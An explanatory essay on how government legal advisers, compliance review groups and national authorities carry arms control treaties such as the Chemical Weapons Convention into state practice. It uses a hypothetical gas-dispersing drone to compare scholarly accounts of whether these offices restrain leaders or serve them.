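# Government Legal Advisers and Compliance Offices as Carriers of Treaty Norms

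## The offices that carry a treaty inside a government

A government legal adviser is a lawyer who tells officials what international law requires. The chief legal adviser usually works in the foreign ministry. A compliance office is any government unit that checks whether the state's own activities meet its treaty obligations. Arms control treaties depend on these advisers and offices for their daily operation, because the diplomats who negotiate a treaty move on to other work once they have signed it.

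Governments need these offices because international law treats a state as a single actor. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, codified this rule in Article 4 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A technician at an air base can therefore put a country in breach of a treaty he has never read. Most of the people who decide what a state does from day to day are in the same position. They manage budgets, write test plans and clear shipments through customs, and they encounter the treaty, if at all, as a line in a procedure someone else wrote.

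An air force laboratory might want to test a small drone that drives people out of a building by releasing an irritant gas of the kind police use against rioters. The laboratory's country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons. The Convention lets police use such gases but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. The drone's legality therefore depends on who will fly it and for what purpose, and the engineers may not know to ask.

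### Who sees the drone, and when

The first people with a chance to notice may be outside the government, in the compliance department of the private firm that makes the gas cartridges. These staff check that the firm obeys laws, licenses and its own published commitments. They work for the seller, know the product well, and see the order, the customer and the stated use before anything ships.

The arms control compliance office usually sits in the defense ministry. Its staff review plans for research, tests and exercises before the activity starts. In the United States, the main such bodies are the Pentagon's compliance review groups. Each arms control agreement has its own group, which examines whether the agreement allows a planned activity.

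If the compliance staff cannot agree on what the Convention means by a "method of warfare", they may refer the question to the foreign ministry's legal adviser. This lawyer sees the treaty negotiations and whatever other officials choose to send, and so tends to act when the government drafts the text and when somebody disputes its meaning. The office is common. The reading list in the United Nations' *The Role of the Legal Adviser* includes a 1964 collection with background papers from eleven countries, among them Colombia, Nigeria and Japan.

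The weapons reviewer checks whether using the same drone would break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, requires its parties to run this check on every new weapon. The reviewer, typically a military lawyer, examines the design, test results and intended use during development or before the forces adopt the weapon. In the US Air Force, different people handle the two checks. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), the service's top uniformed lawyer reviews weapons against the law of war and coordinates with the arms control staff "as necessary".

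Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must name a national authority, an office that collects declarations and deals with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The office receives paperwork from chemical plants, traders, universities and other agencies. Much of it covers the previous year, but states must also declare some planned activities. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists updating the declaration on riot control agents, when required, among each state's duties, so the office's work also covers irritant gases.

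Finally, if the manufacturer finds a buyer abroad, an export licensing agency receives an application that names the goods, the recipient and the declared use. The agency can stop the sale before the drone crosses the border. It works from lists of sensitive goods, many of which come from export control regimes. These are informal groups of supplier states that agree on a list, which each member then enforces under its own law. One office can do several of these jobs. The British national authority, for example, also reviews applications to export certain chemicals and equipment.

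### From treaty text to checkpoint

A treaty obligation usually passes through five stages to reach the laboratory: the treaty text, a national law or directive, a named office, a checkpoint in a procedure, and a written record.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party to adopt the necessary national measures, tell the OPCW about them, and designate or establish a national authority. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws, emphasises criminal law because the ban does not apply to a private chemist until a state has penalties in its own law. The Convention does not specify where the national authority should sit, how large it should be or how it should deal with other ministries. The OPCW tells states that they are free to decide, but that the authority will need enough money, staff and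 knowledge to coordinate the other bodies involved.

States have used that freedom in different ways. Britain placed its authority in the energy ministry. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, the office works under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 and its secondary legislation, which implement the Convention. It gathers information on certain toxic chemicals, licenses the use of the most dangerous ones and hosts OPCW inspectors at industrial and defence sites. Malaysia's national authority, the NACWC, works under a 2005 act and 2007 regulations, with a customs order and a strategic trade law alongside them. To meet the treaty's requirements, Malaysian firms that make certain organic chemicals must file a form each year on what they produced the year before.

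Inside an army or air force, the second stage is more often an order than a statute. The American chain of orders is unusually easy to follow because the documents are public. The Department of Defense's directive *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) is at the top and requires all the department's activities to be fully consistent with US arms control obligations. The Department of the Air Force's *International Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Treaties and Agreements* (2024) is a seven-page policy directive that implements it. The 2026 Air Force instruction then sets out the tasks under that policy in 57 pages. It requires the major commands to run a treaty office or give the work to an existing office, and to make sure that base commanders designate a treaty compliance officer or a point of contact, who reports directly to the commander. Where no one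 holds the title, the duty falls on the commander or a designee.

The drone would go through both main checkpoints in this chain. Air Force program managers must send their program documents to the arms control staff before each acquisition milestone, when a program needs approval to continue. Separately, the Department of Defense requires the head of any military component to seek clearance before research, tests, development, exercises or operations that reasonably raise a compliance issue, and to ask when in doubt.

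A request goes to the compliance review group for the relevant agreement. A treaty manager from the acquisition side of the Pentagon chairs the group, and the policy staff, the General Counsel and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff each supply a member. The chair then sends a recommendation to the under secretary for acquisition, who can certify the activity as consistent with the treaty. The recommendation must include a written rationale and any separate views, including dissents, from parts of the department with a stake in the matter.

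The file on the drone might state that the laboratory may test it for use by military police on bases at home, but may not run trials in combat scenarios. Nobody in the laboratory has read the Convention. They filled in a form and received conditional approval, which is how most treaty obligations reach most workplaces.

The same example shows the weak point of this path, which is that someone has to think that an irritant gas raises an issue. The under secretary may also monitor activities and order reviews unasked, so the system does not depend entirely on people coming forward. But the person who knows most about the drone, and most wants it to fly, normally decides whether to raise the issue.

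### Compliance, implementation and internalization

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance from implementation, either of which can exist without the other. Compliance means that behavior matches the rule. Implementation means putting the commitment into practice by passing laws, issuing regulations, creating institutions and enforcing the result. For example, a country complies on one point if no soldier uses a gas drone as a weapon of war, and it has implemented the Convention if it has a statute, a national authority and a review group.

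Compliance without implementation is the more familiar case. Raustiala recounts that whaling treaties, for most of their history, set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so states could comply while changing almost nothing. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* describes a similar case in Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions without any climate policy.

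A state can also have the law, the office and the forms and still break the rule, and this case matters more for a study of offices. The forbidden activity may never reach the office for review, because its managers do not recognise the issue or do not want to. The office may see the activity but lack the power to stop it. Or the office may follow the procedure correctly using false information. Whaling is an example here too. The Soviet Union submitted reports through the existing reporting system, but Raustiala cites later evidence that it systematically falsified its catch data to appear within the quotas.

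National authorities face a more routine version of the same risk. India's plan for its national authority, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, included checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness. But the OPCW's checklist for governments lists submitting declarations as an obligation and checking them for discrepancies beforehand as a best practice. A state could therefore meet every obligation on the list and still submit figures that nobody has checked.

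This should not be taken as the usual outcome. Raustiala thinks that states often write treaty rules loosely enough that compliance follows, since the rules bind them only if they consent. The gap is most likely where a rule would deprive a powerful part of the government of something it wants.

Internalization, the third word, is the process by which an international rule becomes part of a state's own laws, procedures and habits. In its fullest form officials follow the rule as a matter of course. Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, describes it as movement along a scale with four positions. Conduct may coincide with a rule by chance. People may conform to it when that is convenient. They may comply in order to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. Or they may obey, having made the rule part of their own values. His illustration is a driver doing 100 miles an hour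 who brakes at the sight of a police car, as against one who keeps to the limit on an empty road. (Koh's "compliance" is thus narrower than Raustiala's, since it includes a motive. The broader meaning, behavior that matches the rule whatever the reason, is the one that fits a study of institutions.)

A laboratory engineer may submit a gas-carrying drone for review only because an auditor will look for the signature. An engineer who has internalized the rule designs the drone without the gas, and the compliance office has no record of that choice. This makes compliance offices hard to judge from their files. A review group that has never refused a request may be approving everything without scrutiny, or it may have taught the whole service what not to propose.

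### Does the office change anything?

The main question about these offices is whether they change what a state's security establishment does or only record it. The security establishment includes the armed forces, the defense ministry, the intelligence services and the weapons laboratories. These parts of a state have the strongest reasons to want an exception to a treaty and the best means of hiding one.

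A clean compliance record doesn't show whether an office changed what its government did. Raustiala distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, the desired change in behavior that a rule causes, and he insists that finding effectiveness requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Los Angeles never met federal clean air standards in the decades he considers, yet its days in breach of the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated sixty or fewer in 1999. By the same reasoning, a compliance office that loses many of its arguments could still be shifting policy, and one with a spotless record could be having no effect. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, objects that scholars have overcorrected by no longer measuring compliance, which makes it harder to observe how law affects behavior. She has a point about offices, since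 one has to know whether the drone flew before asking whether the review group stopped it.

American politics contains rough versions of both answers. Critics of arms control complain that the United States may keep to agreements while others fail to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). That complaint makes sense only if something inside the United States holds its forces to the terms. Yet the Congressional Research Service also writes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to change its planned nuclear forces much. If so, even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that anyone had restrained either side.

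The rules that set up the American offices give reasons for both optimism and doubt. The clearance comes before the test, when a refusal can still matter. The Department of the Air Force also bars commands from moving or reclassifying funded arms control positions without the agreement of its arms control staff. But that staff belongs to the Air Force's directorate for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration, so its superiors are also responsible for nuclear forces. The teams that receive chemical weapons inspectors also have two duties, to satisfy the treaty and to protect national security interests at the site.

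Secrecy is the harder problem because far fewer people are in a position to notice a breach, though the treaty obligation stays the same. If the laboratory ran its drone as a special access program, a classified program that only people on a named list may know about, Air Force units would have to take any treaty question to security or counterintelligence offices. The Pentagon sends such cases first to the officials who oversee secret programs, and the chairman of their senior review group brings in the compliance review group. Any treaty on artificial intelligence would also need compliance offices, and much of what it governed might be secret or in private hands.

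## The case that lawyers and procedures hold the state to its treaties

Suppose the minister of defense hears about the laboratory's gas drone and wants it as a weapon of war. He knows that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids this, but neither threats nor appeals to his conscience will stop him. Since the early 1960s, a number of lawyers and political scientists have argued that he might still fail to get the drone, because he needs other people to build it, test it and issue it to soldiers, and those people work under rules that forbid it.

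### Fisher's fence

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor better known for his later work on negotiation, made the argument in "Internal Enforcement of International Rules", an essay in a 1962 book on disarmament. An owner can steer a horse with a carrot and a stick, which work on what the horse wants, or keep it in with a fence, which works even if the horse wants to leave.

States use trade rewards, sanctions and threats of retaliation as incentives in international politics. Fisher describes a different restraint, which is a state's own internal rules. Once a treaty obligation is also a statute or a standing order, an official who breaks the treaty also breaks his own government's rules, and he has to persuade his subordinates to break them with him. In the American system, a colonel who began combat trials of the drone would be disobeying a Pentagon directive, whatever he thought of the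 Convention. The minister could rewrite the directive, but he would need people to draft, clear and sign the new version, and some of them would ask what it was for.

Fisher knew the carrot-and-stick theories well. *Getting to Peace* (2016), a study of his scholarship, describes him working with game theorists and nuclear strategists to understand conflict. He returned to the subject in his 1981 book *Improving Compliance with International Law*. Alexei Roginko, reviewing research on environmental treaties, reports that Fisher used "compliance" broadly, to mean any conduct that conforms with a rule, whatever the motive. By that definition, a minister who wants to cheat but is unable to is complying, though he has no obvious place on Koh's scale from coincidence to obedience.

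In *International Law*, a lecture he gave between the essay and the book, Fisher (1979) told his fellow international lawyers to stop presenting law as a restraint, because it would affect decisions only so far as it helped leaders reach their goals. This advice is consistent with the fence, which does restrain leaders, if the leader who wants an orderly system is the same person who would like to escape from it on a particular day. Fisher compared the statesman to a poker player, who wants to win the hand, to be well placed for the next one, and to have nobody kick over the table. He also remembered boasting, as a government lawyer, about a run of Supreme Court victories. A senior colleague replied that the government wanted to win each case but not every case, since a government that never lost would no longer be under law. A leader who thinks like this has good reason to put up a fence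 in quiet times, even though he will resent it later.

Fisher also argued in the lecture that lawyers should be present when officials choose their goals and when engineers design weapons. His example was the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodia seized in 1975. American aircraft could fly over the fishing boat that seemed to be carrying the crew, or destroy it, but they couldn't talk to the people on board or stop the boat without killing them. Fisher thought that lawyers thinking about the lawful use of force would have asked for better tools. He also wanted a routine for such seizures, so that officials would send the usual reports through the usual channels and a president would not have to treat each one as a test of his will.

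He did not expect perfect obedience. He pointed out that American states often pass unconstitutional laws, and nobody suggests bombing Mississippi when it does. Courts order the offending government to stop and mostly leave past violations alone. On this view, the system is working when officials later correct a breach. This makes the argument more realistic but also harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a correction is coming.

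### The bargain behind the signature

Abram Chayes, who had been the State Department's legal adviser under President Kennedy, traced a treaty's hold on a government to the bargaining within that government before it adopts the treaty. "An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements" (1972) argues that this bargaining leaves officials and agencies with a stake in the result. A leader who later wants to reverse course has to bargain with all of them again.

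*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) cites a list of those involved in American arms control talks that includes the White House's national security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with the Energy Department or NASA sometimes joining in. Each has its own view of the national interest, and the president has to accommodate, trade off or overrule these views before the United States can present a position. Other negotiations also involve many agencies. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, the State Department's draft position went for formal clearance to the Commerce and Energy Departments, the budget office, NASA and several others.

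Some of these officials will run the treaty afterwards, which gives them a reason to negotiate terms they can live with and a reputation to protect. The article's best example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. For most of its first decade, its meetings were like reunions of the people who had drafted it, many of whom would have taken the code's failure as a personal failure.

Chayes and Chayes then add an argument about effort. Decisions take time and attention, and no government can recalculate the merits of every treaty every week. Organizations therefore follow standard procedures, and once a treaty is part of those procedures, compliance is the default. Opponents of the treaty remain in the bureaucracy, but they usually argue over what its words mean because, in the article's phrase, "an advocate of outright violation bears a heavy burden of persuasion." In the case of the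 drone, somebody would circulate a memo arguing that clearing a building with gas is not a "method of warfare", rather than one proposing to violate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

That memo might succeed, so the burden of persuasion protects the treaty's wording better than its purpose. The military may also have reasons for wanting the treaty to survive. During the Cold War, Defense Department witnesses repeatedly testified that arms control with the Soviet Union gave them the predictability they needed for planning.

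Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they are assuming states generally tend to comply, and they do so because the assumption is useful to anyone trying to improve compliance. They write that nobody has produced figures for the famous claim that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time, and that it is hard to see how anyone could. For example, it is unclear whether Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it serves their interests, is equally impossible to prove.

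They also concede that states know they can violate a treaty "in a crunch", even if they don't expect to do so in routine situations. This is a large concession for arms control, where the most important cases tend to be crunches. Their example of the Law of the Sea is also awkward for their argument. The United States had sponsored the negotiations, which lasted more than ten years, but a new administration found the result unacceptable and rejected it, despite the bargaining the agencies had already done. A defender could fairly reply that the United States had not yet joined the treaty, so no American office was running it.

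The argument should also apply more strongly to some countries than to others. Chayes and Chayes suggest that poorer states, which can spend little on coordinating their ministries, may rely on the judgment of whoever they send to the talks. Such a state can end up with a treaty that very few of its officials fought for. As far as outsiders could tell, the Soviet process was broadly similar to the American one but more compartmentalized, and in a compartmentalized government fewer agencies learn what the others are doing.

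### After the drafters leave

Koh argues that compliance becomes standard operating procedure. This would explain how it can continue after the trade negotiators who struck the original deal have retired and their reunions have stopped. An official who joins the air force laboratory twenty years after ratification has no stake in the original deal and may never have heard of it, but she sends her test plan for treaty review because the checklist includes that step. Such habits last, but they cover only the activities that somebody thought to put on the checklist.

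Amichai Cohen's article "Bureaucratic Internalization" (2005), which Nuñez-Mietz cites among earlier work on the subject, locates internalization in domestic government agencies. This means studying individual agencies rather than the state as a whole, although lawyers often speak of a state internalizing a rule. If agencies do the internalizing, a foreign ministry might treat a treaty as part of its daily work while the weapons laboratories under the same government treat it as another agency's responsibility. An observer who interviewed only the diplomats would then greatly overestimate how far the government had internalized the treaty.

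### When legal advice is part of the decision

In *Lawyering compliance with international law*, Nuñez-Mietz (2016) presents a theory of how governments make decisions. His mechanism is what he calls the constitutive rules of foreign policymaking, rather than a statute that stops a leader from acting. A constitutive rule defines what counts as doing something, as the rules of chess define what counts as a move. Under those rules, sliding a rook diagonally doesn't count as a move at all, not even an immoral or disadvantageous one.

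Governments have rules about which officials must handle a minister's wish, and in what form, before it becomes a decision. Nuñez-Mietz calls decision-making "lawyerized" when legal advising has an established function in this process. A ministry with many lawyers would not count as lawyerized if officials consulted them only when they expected a helpful answer.

Under lawyerized decision-making, the minister's plan for the drone has to go to a legal adviser before it can become policy. The adviser raises the Convention, which the minister and his staff might otherwise never have discussed, and has to judge whether the plan complies with it. The theory depends heavily on the legal profession's standards, because consulting a lawyer would be a formality if she could read any treaty to mean anything. Those standards require her to offer a reading that other competent lawyers would recognise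 as legal argument. She could defend using the drone to break up a riot at a military prison, and might try to defend using it to rescue hostages, but she could not credibly tell her colleagues that gassing enemy soldiers in a bunker is not warfare.

Colleagues, predecessors' opinions and, at the extreme, the threat of prosecution keep an adviser within those limits. Nuñez-Mietz cites Ian Johnstone's work on "interpretive communities", the circles of professionals whose shared habits of argument settle which readings of a treaty are plausible. Other works cited deal with the weight of precedent inside the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, and with the criminal liability that lawyers may face for helping officials break the law.

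If she finds no defensible reading, the minister's staff must drop the plan, change it until she can approve it, or find a way around her. Nuñez-Mietz expects this process to push policy toward what the law allows. He doesn't claim to predict which lawful policy the government will choose, since he thinks a theory of compliance only has to explain the gap between law and conduct. He says the mechanism operates only where decision-making is lawyerized, and that it can take time. He tests it on the American interrogation program of 2001–5, which began in violation of international standards and moved toward compliance.

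Nuñez-Mietz distinguishes this from the two usual explanations. On a cost-benefit account, a leader keeps a treaty because breaking it would be unreasonable, given the likely retaliation or loss of reputation. On a moral account, he keeps it because breaking it seems wrong. In Nuñez-Mietz's account, a leader may think a violation would be both profitable and right, and still fail to get it through his own government.

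In practice the three explanations can be hard to tell apart. An economist could count all the lawyers and procedures as a cost, since going around the lawyers takes time and risks a leak. But the explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. If a war makes the gas drone far more valuable and the clearance rules stay the same, a cost-benefit account predicts more pressure to violate the treaty and, past some point, a violation. The organizational account predicts the pressure but not necessarily the violation. If the government instead drops the clearance rules and nothing else changes, a leader with moral objections should keep complying, while one restrained only by the procedure should stop.

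### What the evidence should look like

Each of these accounts would lead us to look for different evidence in the record, though they are similar enough that people often treat them as one.

- If Fisher is right, unlawful orders should run into trouble among the people who have to carry them out, even when everyone knows what the leader wants. They should run into more trouble where domestic rules repeat the treaty's terms. A leader who gets his forbidden weapon promptly, with those rules still on the books, would be strong evidence against him.
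- If Chayes is right, agencies that took part in the original bargain should defend the treaty later, and its opponents should argue about definitions. A reversal should involve a visible fight among agencies. A president who abandons a commitment overnight, without consulting them, would suggest that their stake was worth little.
- Koh's claim implies that compliance should survive changes of government and staff, with officials following the procedure long after they have forgotten the reasons. It would look weak if offices stopped working once their founders or political patrons had left.
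- Cohen's focus on agencies implies differences within a single state. Two ministries under the same treaty should differ in how far they have absorbed it, and a uniform national pattern would make the agencies less interesting.
- Nuñez-Mietz needs a sequence of events: a plan reaches the lawyers, they object on legal grounds, and the plan changes. Violations should be more common where leaders can keep their lawyers out. A clearly untenable legal opinion that survives review by other government lawyers would count heavily against him, because he relies on the profession to rule such opinions out.

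Most of the evidence that lawyers hold governments to treaties is in memos, drafts and dissents. When lawyers stop a government from violating a treaty, outsiders see the same thing as when the government never wanted to violate it. Researchers therefore learn most from scandals and declassified files, so their cases are unrepresentative and probably include too many failures.

### Who maintains the fence

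A government's leaders can change the legal offices and procedures that are meant to hold it to its treaties. They choose the chief legal adviser, decide who may see a secret program, set the compliance office's budget and can often amend the directive that gives the office its powers. Some critics go further and argue that government lawyers mainly serve whoever holds power. But even if these lawyers are honest and skilled, a leader could remove them from the process, and the change might go unnoticed.

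Hathaway (2021) argues that almost no external constraints operate on national security lawyering in the United States. Congress and the courts have mostly opted out of deciding such cases, and foreign partners find it hard to discipline such a powerful country. She asks whether this leaves those whom the law binds as judges in their own case. Secrecy poses a further problem for Nuñez-Mietz's theory, in which professional standards work because other lawyers might read an opinion and find it embarrassing. When an opinion is secret, the interpretive community shrinks to the few people with clearance to read it, and the leader may have picked several of them.

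The defenders' best reply is that compliance does not depend on any one person. In Chayes's account, agencies watch each other, and each has its own reasons to object when another breaks the bargain. This is persuasive for a large weapons program, which needs money, test ranges, contractors and the cooperation of several departments over many years. It is much less persuasive for a small secret activity inside one agency, where a leader needs few people and can choose them.

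## The case that these offices serve power, and the case that design decides

A leader who wants to escape a treaty can ask his lawyers for help instead of fighting them. Sceptics about legal offices think leaders usually use their lawyers this way, and that governments keep lawyers close to their weapons programs because the lawyers are useful. Other scholars think both the sceptics and the defenders generalise too much, since whether an office can refuse a minister depends on how the government designs it.

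### Lawyers as a source of permission

Ian Hurd, a political scientist, argues in *How to Do Things with International Law* (2017) that law restrains governments but that they also use it to justify and enable what they do. One of his cases is the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to use force but lets them defend themselves. Governments that go to war therefore call their wars self-defense, and over the decades they have stretched the term to cover much more. In Hurd's view, the ban on war has also become permissive, because it lets a government present the war it wants as lawful.

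Craig Jones makes a similar argument about much smaller decisions in *The War Lawyers* (2020), a study of the American and Israeli military lawyers who advise on targets. Suppose a commander hesitates over an air strike because a family lives next door. The lawyer explains that the law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. She thinks the harm from this strike would not be excessive if he used a smaller bomb. The smaller bomb reduces the danger to the family, but her advice also gives the commander a reason to strike that he didn't have before. Counting only the strikes that lawyers cancelled would therefore leave out the ones they made easier to approve.

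Conscientious lawyers illustrate this argument better than dishonest ones, who could simply be replaced. In a 2016 article on how presidents draw power from international law, Ingber describes the Obama administration's lawyers as legal scholars who already believed that law binds a president even in war. She writes that they could never have drafted an opinion on targeting Americans that dismissed constitutional protections. They took those protections seriously, but in 2010 they still concluded that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. A drone strike killed him the next year. The lawyers had attached conditions, including that capture be infeasible, which a defender could call restraint, but the agencies that wanted the strike also supplied the facts on which those conditions depended.

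### Choosing the lawyer, the office and the list

A minister can get help of this kind without asking anyone to lie. Suppose he is choosing between two candidates for chief legal adviser, and one has published an article arguing that armies may use irritant gas to rescue hostages. He can appoint her, and she will sincerely give the advice he wants. The professional standards on which Nuñez-Mietz relies don't prevent this, because they only rule out readings that no competent lawyer would offer.

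A minister who dislikes one office's answer can ask another. The American air campaign in Libya in 2011 became the standard example. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute, requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after sixty days unless Congress has approved. According to press reports, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought that the limit applied, while other senior lawyers, including Koh, by then the State Department's legal adviser, thought that the strikes fell short of hostilities. President Obama accepted the second view, which let him continue the campaign. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman complained that a president could now assemble a "coalition of the willing" from among his own lawyers, and that one or two would be enough. *Interpretation Catalysts and Executive Branch Legal Decisionmaking* (Ingber 2013) describes the dispute and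 includes a reply from Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in government, that such decisions are often much more complicated than they look in the newspapers. The limit came from a statute, but a president could choose among his lawyers' readings of a treaty in the same way.

The minister's third option is to consult nobody. If he moves the gas drone into a special access program and leaves the treaty reviewers off the access list, they can't give an opinion on it. Reporters and advocacy groups can do little to make up for this because, as Hathaway points out, anyone who reveals classified matters to them commits a crime.

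Nuñez-Mietz counts precedent among the restraints on a legal adviser, but it can also work in the leader's favor, because each administration can draw on the previous one's most generous reading of its own powers. In *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*, a White House lawyer who had defended the Libya strikes describes how a president's counsel can use opinions by earlier executive branch lawyers. He concedes that this can be "a rigged game", but says it isn't always.

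In all of these examples the leader gets what he wants, but sceptics disagree about whether leaders are in charge. Glennon (2014) argues in *Double Government* that a network of security agency managers defines American national security policy, and that the president controls it only in name. If he is right, a compliance office could have the president's full support and still fail to restrain the security establishment.

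### When compliance is one agency's victory

Rao (2011), in *Public Choice and International Law Compliance*, uses public choice theory, which explains government decisions by the interests of the officials who make them. Her subtitle calls the American executive branch a "they" rather than an "it". The agencies that advise the president often disagree about what international law requires, and the executive branch has not coordinated them consistently, so each has a reason to compete for control of the question.

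In the gas drone case, the foreign ministry might want a broad reading of "method of warfare", because its diplomats have to defend the country's record in The Hague, while the defense ministry wants a narrow one. If the foreign ministry wins, outsiders see a state complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. On Rao's account, that compliance is the result of a contest between agencies. The foreign ministry may have won because it chaired the meeting, and it could lose the same argument next year if someone else is chairing.

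Chayes studied a similar group of agencies and concluded that their bargaining would give them a stake in the treaty. Rao instead predicts that competing agencies will exploit "softness" in international law, meaning places where it is imprecise, open-ended or unenforceable. Officials gain by keeping their options open, so our two ministries might fight over the drone and still agree that "method of warfare" should stay vague. Rao suggests that if officials elsewhere face the same incentives, this may help explain why international law as a whole is not clearer or better observed.

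Governments can use all of these methods, sometimes several at once, but the sceptics have more trouble explaining a refusal. They can say that if the lawyer approves the drone, she has supplied permission, and that if she blocks it, her agency has won. Because their theory fits both results, it cannot be used to predict how often each one happens. Libya is also a slightly awkward example for them. If the president did look for a friendlier lawyer, he presumably thought that proceeding without one would hurt him in some way.

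### Building an office that can refuse

Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, accepts much of the sceptics' premise. Katyal, who had just won a Supreme Court case for a Guantánamo detainee, thought that Congress had largely given up checking the president. He proposed making parts of the executive check one another.

Katyal wanted three main changes. Agencies should overlap so that no single department controls a question. Civil servants should have more protection, with the Foreign Service as one model, because people who stay for decades build expertise and do not owe their careers to the current president. A new, independent Director of Adjudication should settle disputes between agencies, taking over that job from the Office of Legal Counsel, which also advises the president. Katyal would still have let the president depart from these checks temporarily when the need was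 great.

Katyal's overlap closely resembles the competition that worried Rao. Whether it restrains anyone depends on which offices must approve a decision. If every office has to sign before a drone can fly, adding a second office gives someone else the power to refuse. But if the minister may rely on whichever office agrees with him, a second office makes it easier for him to get approval. An organization chart doesn't show which rule applies, so anyone studying these offices has to find out whose signature is necessary.

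Another objection is democratic, and Katyal discusses it through the work of Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice. Kagan had argued for more presidential involvement in agency decisions, partly because it makes the government more accountable. Voters can remove a president but not a career official who keeps stalling the president's policies. This objection is weaker when the official is enforcing a treaty that an earlier elected government ratified and the current one has not left.

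Ingber, who worked in the State Department's legal office from 2006 to 2012, thinks Rao and Ackerman have misunderstood how decisions reach a president. Thousands of agency lawyers interpret the law every day, and the president decides almost none of these questions himself. The few he sees reach him as policy choices, after lower officials have removed some options on legal grounds. She cites an older comparison of the president to a customer at a Chinese restaurant, who can order anything on the menu but can't get a French dish like coq au vin.

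Her own explanation centers on the "interpretation catalyst," an event that forces the government to take a legal position, such as a lawsuit, a speech, a soldier's request for guidance or a report to a treaty committee. The catalyst largely determines who drafts the answer, how long they have and whom they are trying to satisfy. In a lawsuit, Justice Department litigators are defending something the government has already done. For a report to a treaty committee, State Department lawyers write the draft, and officials want to show the country's record at its best.

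Ingber illustrates this with the Convention against Torture. In its early years, the Bush administration consistently maintained that the relevant provisions did not cover its detention of people captured in war. Article 15 forbids the use "in any proceedings" of a statement shown to have been made under torture, except as evidence against the torturer. In its 2005 report, the United States avoided saying whether this covered the panels that reviewed detentions at Guantánamo. When the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty asked directly, the American delegation answered in spring 2006 that the United States was obligated to follow Article 15 in those panels. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon's general counsel had barred such statements from military commissions, the courts that tried some of the detainees.

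Ingber thinks that if the question had first come up in court, the government might have avoided this position or reached the opposite one, because its litigators were resisting any extension of detainees' rights. She doesn't attribute the answer to any single factor, and Defense Department lawyers may have drafted it. It is also hard to know how much the government gave up, since someone still had to establish that torture had produced the statement, and the United States had attached its own understanding of "torture" when it ratified the treaty. Still, a government that had been avoiding a treaty obligation accepted it after the question went to different people through a routine procedure.

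A compulsory clearance before a weapons test would be a catalyst that a government creates on purpose, and it would bring in people whose job is the treaty. Their first answer matters more because legal positions tend to last. Lawyers value consistency, and once several agencies have agreed on a paragraph, they reuse it for years. A bad opinion on the gas drone would be hard to change for the same reason. *The Obama War Powers Legacy* (Ingber 2016) examines the internal forces that entrench executive power.

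In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), Ingber also argues that those who fear the bureaucracy and those who place their hopes in it both overestimate how freely it can act. In her view, officials are neither all-powerful nor unaccountable, and they are not a complete cure for a dangerous president. That leaves room for an office to slow a minister down or make him put his reasons in writing, even if it cannot stop him for good.

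### What the armed forces already wanted

An office's rules may matter less than the habits of the service it reviews. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, tested this on three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilian targets and the use of chemical weapons. Submarines sank merchant ships without warning almost from the first day of the war. The bombing of cities stayed limited for some months and then escalated. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other on the battlefield.

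Perhaps states kept to the rules that were strongest. To check this, Legro needed a measure of strength that did not depend on whether states later obeyed, and he used three:

- Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what it forbids.
- Durability is how long the rule has been in effect and how well it has survived challenges and violations.
- Concordance is how widely governments accept the rule in treaties and diplomatic discussions.

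The submarine rule did best overall. Agreements of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. The bombing rule did worst, because governments never adopted the code that a commission of jurists had drafted at The Hague in the early 1920s. The gas rule ranked between them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but the United States had not ratified it.

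Legro's rival explanation was organizational culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about how it ought to fight. He inferred these beliefs from sources such as planning documents, internal correspondence, regulations, exercises and memoirs. If a service's preferred way of fighting included the forbidden method, he expected it to push for escalation even against a strong rule. Otherwise, he expected restraint even under a weak one.

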